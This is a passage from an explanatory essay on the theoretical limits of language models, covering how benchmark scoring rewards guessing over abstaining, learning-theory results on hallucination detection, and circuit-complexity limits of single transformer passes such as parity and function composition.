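They put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring instructions could still favour a fair answer containing invented facts over "I don't know".

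OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

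Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model ought to answer. If its chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. For t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of only two-thirds.)

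Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT used to do it. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include the penalty in each question, so that a model can adapt to it. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, since developers give less attention to specialised hallucination tests.

The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), corrects the penalty to 3 and adds an experiment in which four models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice each. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This check is powerful for facts the model has never seen, because two independent random guesses at a birthday match only once in 365 tries. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

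| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three models and a third for the fourth, but every model's accuracy fell. A developer optimizing for accuracy would therefore leave out the check. With a penalty of 1 per error stated in the questions, the check improved all four scores. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

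The experiment is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages a useful technique. It is less clear whether better scoring would also produce better training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used penalties of this kind as the reward in reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and found no consistent gains. Each training run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the approach.

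### What search and reasoning change

Theorem 2 assumes that the model has only its training examples, which is no longer true when it can search. For example, a search engine that has indexed an obituary can easily find a birthday that appears only there, which a base model would struggle to recall. Search lets the system tell valid statements from invalid ones more often, which lowers err_iiv and therefore the bound in the general theorem.

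Search doesn't help a model find a birthday that no accessible source lists. If the search finds nothing and the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, guessing still has a higher expected score.

Reasoning helps with errors that have a different cause. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1, which can be found by spelling the word. But the model receives text as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

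Kalai and colleagues classify this as a poor-model error and prove a separate bound for such cases. Their example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the next words should be "her mind", and if the sentence starts with "He", they should be "his mind". The trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both sentences and must be wrong at least half the time. Any model that can use the whole sentence avoids the problem.

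If a birthday is missing from the training text, neither reasoning nor combining several models trained on that text can recover it. Disagreement among the models, or between two answers from one model, is still a useful reason to abstain.

### What OpenAI "admitted"

On 18 September 2025, Computerworld ran an article by Gyana Swain about the paper under the headline "OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws". Illinois Tech's library cites both the article and the paper in a guide, and tells readers that we now know hallucinations are inevitable, even if they become less frequent.

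OpenAI had published the opposite conclusion 13 days earlier. In its post, it listed the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception and wrote, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Kalai and Vempala had also warned in their original paper against reading it as proof that hallucinations are inevitable.

The headline is roughly right about base models and rare facts, and wrong about the assistants that people use. OpenAI does say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, and it is easy to mistake this for the same admission. But a system that gets 80% of questions right and declines the other 20% is not fully accurate, and it never hallucinates. (OpenAI has an obvious interest in the more hopeful reading. In this case, the mathematics supports it.)

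Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made a stronger objection in The Conversation the same month. He argued that users expect confident answers and would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. He also pointed to the cost of the extra computation needed to estimate uncertainty. If he is right, hallucination could persist for commercial reasons even though no theorem requires it.

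OpenAI argues in its post that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori. That is true of clear-cut cases, but some methods do take more computation. The double check in the Nature experiment needed two answers and a comparison for each question.

The effect on users depends largely on how well a model chooses when to abstain, since only some abstentions replace an answer that would have been right. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of questions, up from 20.2% with a simpler confidence filter, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, however, the selector scored worse than a system that never answers.

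Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten small open models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models' internal activity carried information about which questions were answerable, yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small add-on that read this activity improved decisions about when to answer and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

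Vempala suggests that the threshold can also vary with the setting. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz may prefer a guess, but someone checking the load limit of a lift would not.

Commercial models have moved some way towards abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, the highest in the company's October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

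The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no abstentions therefore has a rate of 100%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's figures imply it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

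Argon's low rate has the drawback that worries Xing. Its net score is outside the top three, which means it gets fewer than half of the questions right and leaves about half or more without a full answer. The questions are difficult, though, and people who ask a chatbot about everyday matters should see far fewer refusals.

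## Why correct examples alone cannot teach a system to spot errors

A model that abstains only when it would be wrong must be able to tell its errors from its correct answers. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that a program usually can't learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone. Their proof uses a theory of language learning that E. Mark Gold began in 1967 and Dana Angluin extended in 1980. In this theory, a "language" is any set of strings. In the proof about hallucinations, it is the set of all true statements.

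Neural networks don't appear in the theory, which allows the learner unlimited time and memory. The limits it establishes come from missing information, so they don't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

### Gold's game

In Gold's setting, an adversary picks a language from a list that the learner also has, then shows the learner its strings one at a time. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat strings, but every string in the language must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the list. It succeeds if, from some step on, every guess is right. Nobody tells the learner whether its guesses are right, and it never sees a string marked as invalid.

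Integers can stand in for sentences. Suppose the list of candidates contains "all integers from i upward" for every integer i, and also "all integers". An obvious strategy is to take the lowest number shown so far, m, and guess "from m upward". If the truth is "from −3 upward", then −3 eventually appears and the guess is right from then on. But if the truth is "all integers", lower numbers keep appearing and the learner keeps changing its guess forever. Always guessing "all integers" would be right in that case but wrong in every other.

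No cleverer strategy works. The adversary starts by showing 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "from 0 upward", or it would fail when that is the truth. As soon as it does, the adversary shows −1 and resumes counting upward. The learner must now eventually guess "from −1 upward", and the adversary responds with −2. If this goes on forever, every integer appears, so the truth is "all integers", and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

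Angluin showed that a learner can handle a list of candidates exactly when each one has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. If the learner is a program, it must also be able to compute the tell-tales. The number 5 is a tell-tale for "from 5 upward". "All integers" has none, because any finite set of integers also fits "from m upward", where m is the lowest number in the set. Removing "all integers" would make the list learnable.

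### Generating without knowing the language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's game but has the learner output a new valid string at each step instead of naming the language. The learner succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some step on.

In the integer game, any integer above the largest one seen belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. A generator that picks such an integer is right from the first step, even though it never identifies the true candidate.

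Judging whether a given number is valid is harder. Suppose the learner has seen every integer from 0 to 999,999. −1000 is valid if the true set is all integers, but not if it is the integers from 0 upward. If −1000 or anything lower turns up later, the learner will know that −1000 is valid, but no finite number of correct examples can show that it is invalid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is difficult because, for some lists, no unseen string belongs to every language that fits the examples. Their algorithm goes down the list and keeps a language if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier language that fits. Each language it keeps therefore lies inside the one kept before it. Eventually the true language is always among those kept, and the smallest one is either the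 true language or a part of it, so its strings are safe to output. The algorithm can't tell when it has reached this point, and it may keep switching to smaller languages, which restricts its output to an ever narrower part of the true language.

### How much a generator has to leave out

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that a model must sometimes give up some valid outputs to avoid hallucinating. A model has breadth if it can output every valid string that wasn't in its training data. If a list of candidate languages doesn't allow identification, no model that writes token by token can reliably combine full breadth with zero hallucinations, however many random examples it gets. The theorem allows any finite computation before each token, so it also covers a model that uses a code interpreter or another model.

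Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved a similar result for every possible generator, using the integer list above. They stop the examples at some point and consider everything the generator would output from then on. The generator may make finitely many errors, and strings it has already seen or produced count toward covering the language. The adversary's trick still works. While the examples are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the generator must reach a point where it would output only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1, waits until the generator would output only finitely many numbers below −1, and continues downward. The correct language is all the integers, but the generator repeatedly reaches points where it would leave out infinitely many of them.

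Charikar and Pabbaraju count this as further evidence that language models with desirable properties must hallucinate. Their conclusion treats full breadth as desirable, which is a very demanding standard. A chatbot would fail it if there were even one true sentence, of any length, that it could never produce, though no user would notice the omission.

Kleinberg and the mathematician Fan Wei later measured how much of a language a generator must leave out. They proposed ranking the language's strings and finding the share of the top n that the generator outputs as n grows. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), they noted that this share could be zero for the 2024 algorithm. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they proved that a better algorithm can guarantee half and that no algorithm can guarantee more.

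The generator misses half of the strings mainly because the adversary shows them first. The adversary shows one string for each string the generator outputs, and the generator gets no credit for strings already shown, so it can lose about half of them even if it knows the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, point out that with C outputs per example the benchmark becomes C/(C + 1), which is 90% for nine outputs. This doesn't contradict Charikar and Pabbaraju, because their generator stops receiving examples, while this one keeps learning from them.

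A generator that covers half of the target overall can still leave large gaps. Suppose the adversary counts down through −1, −2, −3 and so on. A cautious generator that never goes below the lowest number seen will output only positive numbers. A bolder one could guess one step below each new low, answering −1 with −2. If the truth is "from i upward", there are only finitely many new lows, so it makes finitely many wrong guesses and still counts as successful. If the truth is "all integers", it covers a share of the negative numbers too.

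Betting doesn't help with every list. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei showed that some lists force every successful generator to leave sparse regions of unlimited size. Their November 2026 paper adds that when strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, the best generator for one language may have to do worse on another. The trade-off is therefore mild for overall coverage but can be severe in particular regions.

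Other researchers have loosened the requirements. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) only requires the output to match the proportions of different groups of strings in the data. Karbasi and colleagues report that this is possible for every numbered list. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) replaces the ban on errors with separate targets for precision (the share of output that is valid) and recall (the share of the language that the output covers).

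### From generators to detectors

Karbasi and colleagues replaced the learner with a detector. It sees a stream of true statements and can check whether a given language model can output any particular string. From some step on, it must correctly determine whether everything the model can output is true. They proved that a detector can do this for a list of candidate languages exactly when a learner can identify the correct language from that list.

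Suppose the model under test can output any integer. It hallucinates if only the integers from 0 upward are correct, but not if all integers are. An adversary shows the detector 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reports hallucination, which it must eventually do in case only the integers from 0 upward are correct. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward until the next report, then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the model never hallucinated and the detector was wrong infinitely often.

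The general proof turns any working detector into a learner that wins Gold's game. The learner treats each candidate language as if it were a model's output. Examples eventually rule out every candidate that is missing some valid string, and the detector rules out any that contain an invalid string. The first candidate left on the list is the correct language.

Karbasi and colleagues also proved that labelled errors remove the obstacle for every numbered list. In this version, every possible string eventually appears, labelled valid or invalid. The detector treats the model as sound until it finds a string labelled invalid that the model can output. If the model can produce a falsehood, that string will eventually appear labelled invalid, and the detector will find it.

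This result is weaker than it sounds, because the detector doesn't generalise from one error to another and relies on somebody eventually labelling every possible statement. Karbasi and colleagues take the theorem as support for training on human feedback, but leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it works when some labels are wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues likewise found that labelled errors make full breadth possible without hallucination.

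### Where labelled errors come from

Human ratings are the usual, though imperfect, example of labeled errors. A rater who marks a false statement as false supplies the label the theorem requires. But raters miss errors, and many only say which of two answers they prefer, even though both may be false.

If a program fails a correct software test, it is wrong on at least one input, but a program that passes may still fail on others. Proof checkers, which some AI systems already use, can determine whether any formal proof is valid, but a theorem may still be true even if the checker rejects a proof of it.

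Tests and checkers also let a learner choose what to ask about. Charikar and Pabbaraju study a learner that can ask whether any string is valid, and compare this to training on human feedback. Suppose the valid strings are the integers from −1000 upward and the learner has seen 0. It can ask about −1, −2, −4, doubling each time, until it learns that −1024 is invalid. That takes 11 questions, and nine more find the exact boundary by halving the remaining range each time. Without such answers, a billion correct examples would not rule out −1001.

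An outside source that lists only correct items can still supply negative examples, meaning items labelled as errors, if the list is complete. For example, a system that can search a complete register of court rulings can label any case missing from it as invented. Ordinary text also contains negative examples, in corrections, fact-checks and marked exam answers. More reasoning, more memory or extra agents don't add information about errors if they all work from the same correct examples.

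### No deadline

A guarantee "in the limit" puts no bound on how many examples a learner needs before it succeeds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidate languages, "all strings" and "strings of even length". A learner can guess "even length" until an odd string appears, and it will eventually be right. But no fixed number of examples is enough to be sure, because the adversary choosing the examples can hold back the odd strings for arbitrarily long.

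For generation from a finite list of candidate languages, some fixed number of examples is always enough, but it can be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit* (the same main title as the 2024 paper), trace the problem to languages with a large but finite overlap. Once the adversary has shown every string that two candidates share, any new string is wrong for at least one of them. For pairs of context-free grammars, rules that can describe patterns such as matching brackets, no program can calculate how many examples are enough. For regular languages, which simpler rules define, the number can grow double-exponentially with the number of candidates. For three languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a ten-state machine, the paper's upper bound is 2^1000 examples.

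Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for random data and without the breadth requirement, the probability of failure can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the constants in that rate depend on the unknown distribution of the data, so the theorem doesn't give the error rate for any particular number of examples.

The negative results don't cover finite data either. Arenas and colleagues note that many people took Gold's theorem to support the idea that children need innate knowledge to learn grammar. Language models have since learned a great deal of grammar from text that is mostly correct. This is consistent with Gold's theorem, which concerns exact identification against an adversary, but it shows that the theorem predicts little about ordinary learning.

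### Detectors that work anyway

The impossibility result for hallucination detection applies to detectors that see only correct examples. Readers can easily miss that condition and conclude that all hallucination detectors are impossible. An abstract by Karbasi and colleagues on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML states that detection "is impossible for most collections of languages", and the condition becomes clear only in the next sentence, which turns to labelled errors.

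The theorem concerns a verdict on everything a model could ever output. Even with only correct examples, it doesn't rule out checking one answer at a time, as most practical detectors do. A detector can trivially succeed in the limit on any single string, including −1000, by reporting "false" until the string appears among the true examples. But this method is useless because it rejects every truth the detector hasn't seen yet. A practical detector could instead reply "can't tell" about −1000, but the theorem requires a yes or no.

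Real examples also don't usually come from an adversary who hides the informative ones. Suppose numbers arrive at random and −1000, if valid, makes up at least 1% of them. If it is valid, the chance of not seeing it in 1,000 examples is at most about 1 in 23,000, so its absence is strong evidence that it is invalid. Karbasi and colleagues say their results extend to random data, but in that setting a valid string can be arbitrarily rare.

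They argue that a negative result in such a simplified model suggests that detection is even harder in practice. In some ways it is, since real data contain errors and some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false. But real detectors can also use information that the theorem leaves out, such as how models behave when they guess. Comparing two answers from the same model, as in the Nature experiment, needs no labelled errors. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, includes one such method, SelfCheck-NLI, whose scores range from about 53 to 92 depending on the task.

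Other detectors learn from labelled errors. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a detector for satellite and aerial images, built on a small language model and trained on labels that marked both the presence and the type of each hallucination. But no set of labels covers everything. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors based on a model's internal activity did poorly on data unlike their training data, and recommends testing every detector on a different dataset from the one used to build it.

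*The Detectability Gap* (2026) presents a hallucination detector for a diffusion language model, a type that refines a whole text over many steps instead of writing one token after another. The detector caught 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three sets of factual questions, often well before the model had finished its answer. It also wrongly flagged up to 30% of the correct answers.

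## What one pass through a transformer cannot compute

Unlike the proofs about hallucination, which hold for any network architecture, some impossibility results depend on the transformer's design. They identify specific tasks that a single forward pass can't do for prompts of every length.

The limit comes from the fixed number of layers, since a longer prompt gives the model more to combine but no extra sequential steps.

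### Why a pass fits into a shallow circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that shallow circuits with majority gates can solve. The proof assumes that for a prompt of n tokens, every number inside the network has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to store the position of any token but not the whole prompt.

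The proof replaces the network with a circuit, piece by piece. Most operations, such as scoring how relevant one position is to another, take a few short numbers as input. Those numbers have only polynomially many possible combinations of values, so a circuit of depth three can store every answer in a lookup table. The exception is attention's sum over all n positions, but majority gates can add n short numbers in a fixed depth, s. A network with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This depth doesn't depend on n, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

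Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. Parallelism makes it practical to train huge models, but it also keeps each pass shallow. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that common versions of a rival design, the state-space model, also fall inside TC0. State-space models update a running summary as they read, and they had seemed to avoid these limits.

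The theorem no longer applies once a model rereads its own output, so it doesn't cover chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. But a thousand copies that each run one pass and then vote would still form a TC0 circuit. The limits also concern what happens as inputs grow longer, so they don't rule out success on short ones.

Real models store numbers in a fixed format, often 16 bits, which is less precise than the theorem allows. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with fixed precision fall inside AC0, which lacks majority gates. A fixed format limits how far a model can count. In the standard 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, show that one type of fixed-precision transformer, without information about token positions, can recognise "exactly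 five a's" but not "more a's than b's". Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound is more convincing because it holds even for transformers with more precision than real models have.

### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a performer hides a ball under one of five cups and then shuffles the cups n times. Finding the ball means multiplying n permutations of five objects. The obvious method takes n steps, one per shuffle. A faster method merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until one remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n, which the class NC1 allows, but a transformer's number of layers stays fixed as n grows.

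David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that shuffles of five cups can encode every other problem in the class. The encoding uses shuffles as logic gates. A simple version needs three cups, with the ball under the first, and two yes/no values, x and y:

1. If x is yes, swap the cups in positions 1 and 2.
2. If y is yes, swap the cups in positions 2 and 3.
3. Repeat both steps.

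If only x or only y is yes, the same swap happens twice and cancels out. If both are yes, the ball moves to position 2, so it moves exactly when "x and y" is true. To evaluate a longer formula, a longer sequence can use this whole procedure in place of a single swap. With five cups, suitable shuffles can be nested this way to any depth. With four or fewer, the shuffles all cancel out after a few levels, and a theorem cited in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) places those smaller problems in TC0.

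If one pass could follow five cups through any number of shuffles, shallow circuits could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Merrill and colleagues say in their abstract that state-space models are "provably unable" to track chess moves or evaluate code. This claim depends on the classes being different, an assumption they state in the paper but not in the abstract.

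Random lists are hard too, not just a few contrived ones. Anyone can turn a hard list into a completely random one by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbours, adding one more random shuffle at the end, and merging each added shuffle with the original next to it. The final shuffle is easy to undo afterwards, so a method that worked on most random lists would solve every list with high probability. Under a slightly stronger version of the same assumption, one pass must therefore fail on a substantial share of random lists at some lengths. A model could still answer correctly up to some length and decline longer lists.

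### The birthday of Chopin's father

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit that needs no assumption about complexity classes but covers only a single layer. In their example, a model is told that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771, and is then asked for the birthday of Frédéric's father. The answer requires function composition, with one lookup to find the father and a second to find his birthday.

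In the proof, Grace has a list of fathers, Faye has a list of birthdays, and Xavier has a question asking for the birthday of someone's father. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace tells him that the father is Nicolas. Faye doesn't know whose birthday he needs, so her message must let him work out any birthday on her list. With n people and n possible dates, there are n^n possible lists, so she needs n·log₂ n bits to identify hers. If she sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will get some birthday wrong for at least one of them.

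An attention layer has the same bottleneck. Each of its H attention heads, which work in parallel, computes a weighted average by dividing one sum by another. Faye's part of the prompt contributes d numbers to the top sum, where d is the head's dimension, and one number to the bottom sum. If each number has p bits, her facts can influence the answer only through H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

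H(d + 1)p < n·log₂ n.

If R is the difference between the two sides, the layer answers at least R/(3n·log₂ n) of questions wrongly when the functions are random.

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 heads of dimension 128 in each layer. With 16-bit numbers, the left side is 28 × 129 × 16 = 57,792 bits. A single layer of that size must make mistakes once there are more than about 4,700 people. For 10,000 people it would need 132,877 bits, so it must get at least 19% of the questions wrong.

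A single layer can compute very little, however. Peng and colleagues point out that their argument also applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. Before the first layer, that token contains no information about Einstein, so the layer can't use it to select his birthplace. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and two are enough for this task, because the first can copy Einstein's name to the last token and the second can use it to look up his birthplace.

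The paper's discussion acknowledges that its results on composition "break down for multiple layers". The introduction is worded less carefully: it says it is important for large language models to compose functions reliably, then states, "In this paper we prove that they cannot". The authors suspected that deeper models had the same weakness but hadn't proved it.

### Longer chains and deeper networks

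Later that year, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved a limit for any fixed number of layers, again without relying on an unproved assumption. The task is a chain of L lookups, each of which uses the result of the one before. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, with the last lookup's table first. Nearly all current language models are decoders, in which the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. The intermediate results are therefore not available at the tables near the start of the prompt, and the model has to work through the chain from the end of the prompt, layer by layer.

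Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers fails at this task whenever

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

A small network with one more layer succeeds. An encoder, where each token can also use later tokens, needs only about log L layers. The proof relies on information flowing only from earlier tokens to later ones, and proving a comparable limit for encoders would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

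The exponent shrinks so quickly that the theorem doesn't apply to any prompt that could exist. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that it would start to apply to Qwen-2.5-7B at about 10^(10^34) tokens. By the same formula, it wouldn't apply even to a two-layer network with heads of that size until about 10^1,218 tokens.

Kurtulush found that models struggle with long chains of steps even in problems of ordinary length. When Qwen-2.5-32B had to answer school maths problems within 32 tokens, which left almost no room for working, it got 54% of one-step problems right but only 18% of those with four to six steps. The limited depth of each pass is a plausible cause, but the theorem doesn't predict these numbers.

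None of these limits relies on the exponential time hypothesis, so its refutation in October 2026 left them intact. Several do rely on other unproved assumptions:

| Task that is out of reach | Machine | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Following five cups through any number of shuffles | One pass, any fixed number of layers | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Filling in the yes/no spreadsheet | One pass, any fixed number of layers | TC0 ≠ P |
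| Deciding whether a list of logical conditions is satisfiable | One pass, any fixed number of layers | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | One pass, any fixed number of layers | None |
| Composing two functions | One layer | None |
| Chaining L lookups | Decoder with L layers | None |

Merrill and Sabharwal also listed the impossibility result for the permanent as conditional, but noted that Eric Allender had proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC0. Later work placed transformers inside that stricter version, according to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a 2026 survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues. Together, the two results show, without the earlier assumption, that one pass through a transformer cannot compute the permanent.

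### Parity, the limit that moved

The most often misquoted result is about parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is the cup problem with two cups, where each 1 swaps the cups and each 0 leaves them in place.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that transformers with hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, can't compute parity for inputs of every length. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the input bits can draw every head's attention to those bits, layer by layer. The output then depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. In a long enough string, at least one remaining bit therefore has no effect on the output, even though flipping it changes the parity.

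Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over all positions. For these, Hahn proved the weaker result that, under a smoothness assumption, changing one bit of a string of length n changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The network can still give the right answer, but its confidence must fall as the string grows.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a soft-attention transformer that computes parity for strings of any length. It has two layers:

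1. The first layer averages all the bits, which gives the number of 1s, k, divided by the length. It then marks position k.
2. One head in the second layer gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. Comparing their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd.

For the string 1011, k is 3, so the network marks position 3 and outputs "odd". Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits without error. As Hahn's result requires, the probability it assigned to the right answer was barely above 0.5. At a length of about 1,000, the formula puts that probability at roughly 0.5000005 at most.

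Their construction required each position to know the total length of the string. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this and other unrealistic features but needed two more layers. They also proved that a single layer isn't enough to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits this is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For any one-layer transformer it grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

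Even for a single attention layer, the limit depends on the number of heads. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that one layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits.

Kurtulush nevertheless cites Hahn's theorem and concludes that "transformers are provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale". Scale does matter, because a larger network can handle longer strings. Part of the claim is defensible at fixed precision, since AC0 doesn't contain parity and so no given network can handle every length. The paper also uses the claim to interpret results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions it had labelled a form of parity. The models scored between 82% and 95% there without chain of thought, which would be strange if they couldn't do the task.

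Yuan and colleagues make a similar mistake in their survey when they write that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision "cannot, for instance, compute multi-digit addition". Addition is in AC0, the weakest class on the ladder. In 2,748 + 5,256, the thousands column receives a carry because the units add up to 14 and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, which passes the carry along. In general, a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column between them adds up to 9. All columns can check this at the same time, without waiting for the carry to move across.

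The fact that addition is in AC0 doesn't by itself prove that a particular fixed-size transformer can add. But Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their width can grow polynomially with the length of the prompt. The circuit bounds therefore give no reason to call addition impossible.

Peng and colleagues fall into the same confusion when they try to explain why models fail at multiplying long numbers. They treat multiplication as a case of circuit evaluation, which is complete for P. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit may well be too hard for one pass, but the circuit for multiplication isn't arbitrary, and Merrill and colleagues note that even the product of a list of long numbers can be computed in TC0.

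### Weights that training doesn't find

A proof about expressivity concerns what a network can compute with some choice of weights, but training may not find those weights. Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that let a transformer compute parity, yet the transformers they trained didn't learn it.

The failure occurs partly because changing any one bit can reverse the correct answer, yet an attention head that averages n bits gives each one a weight of only about 1/n. When a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5000005, a tiny error in the weights is enough to make it choose the wrong one. Training also gains little from partial progress, because on random strings of 20 bits, a model that has learned to use 19 of them is still right only half the time.

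(Some networks do better. A simple feed-forward network can learn parity for strings of one fixed length, as David Rumelhart and colleagues showed in 1986.)

Chiang and Cholak found a related problem in a much easier task, deciding whether a string starts with a 1. Transformers trained on short strings could fail on longer ones. In the network they built by hand for this task, the first position's share of attention is e^c/(e^c + n − 1), where c is a fixed score and n is the string's length. With c = 5, that share is 89% at n = 20 but only 13% at n = 1,000. Multiplying the scores by log n keeps attention on the first position. This change fixed the problem and also helped machine translation systems trained on short sentences handle longer ones.

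A failed training run is weak evidence that a task is impossible for a transformer. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers with a fixed number of layers didn't learn to multiply permutations of five objects, as the theory predicts, while a one-layer recurrent network did. But the transformers also struggled with easier versions that no theorem rules out. Success would be more informative. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that if a transformer learned a task thought to lie outside TC0 and generalised perfectly to harder cases, that would hint that the task is in TC0 after all.

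### What a little more depth buys

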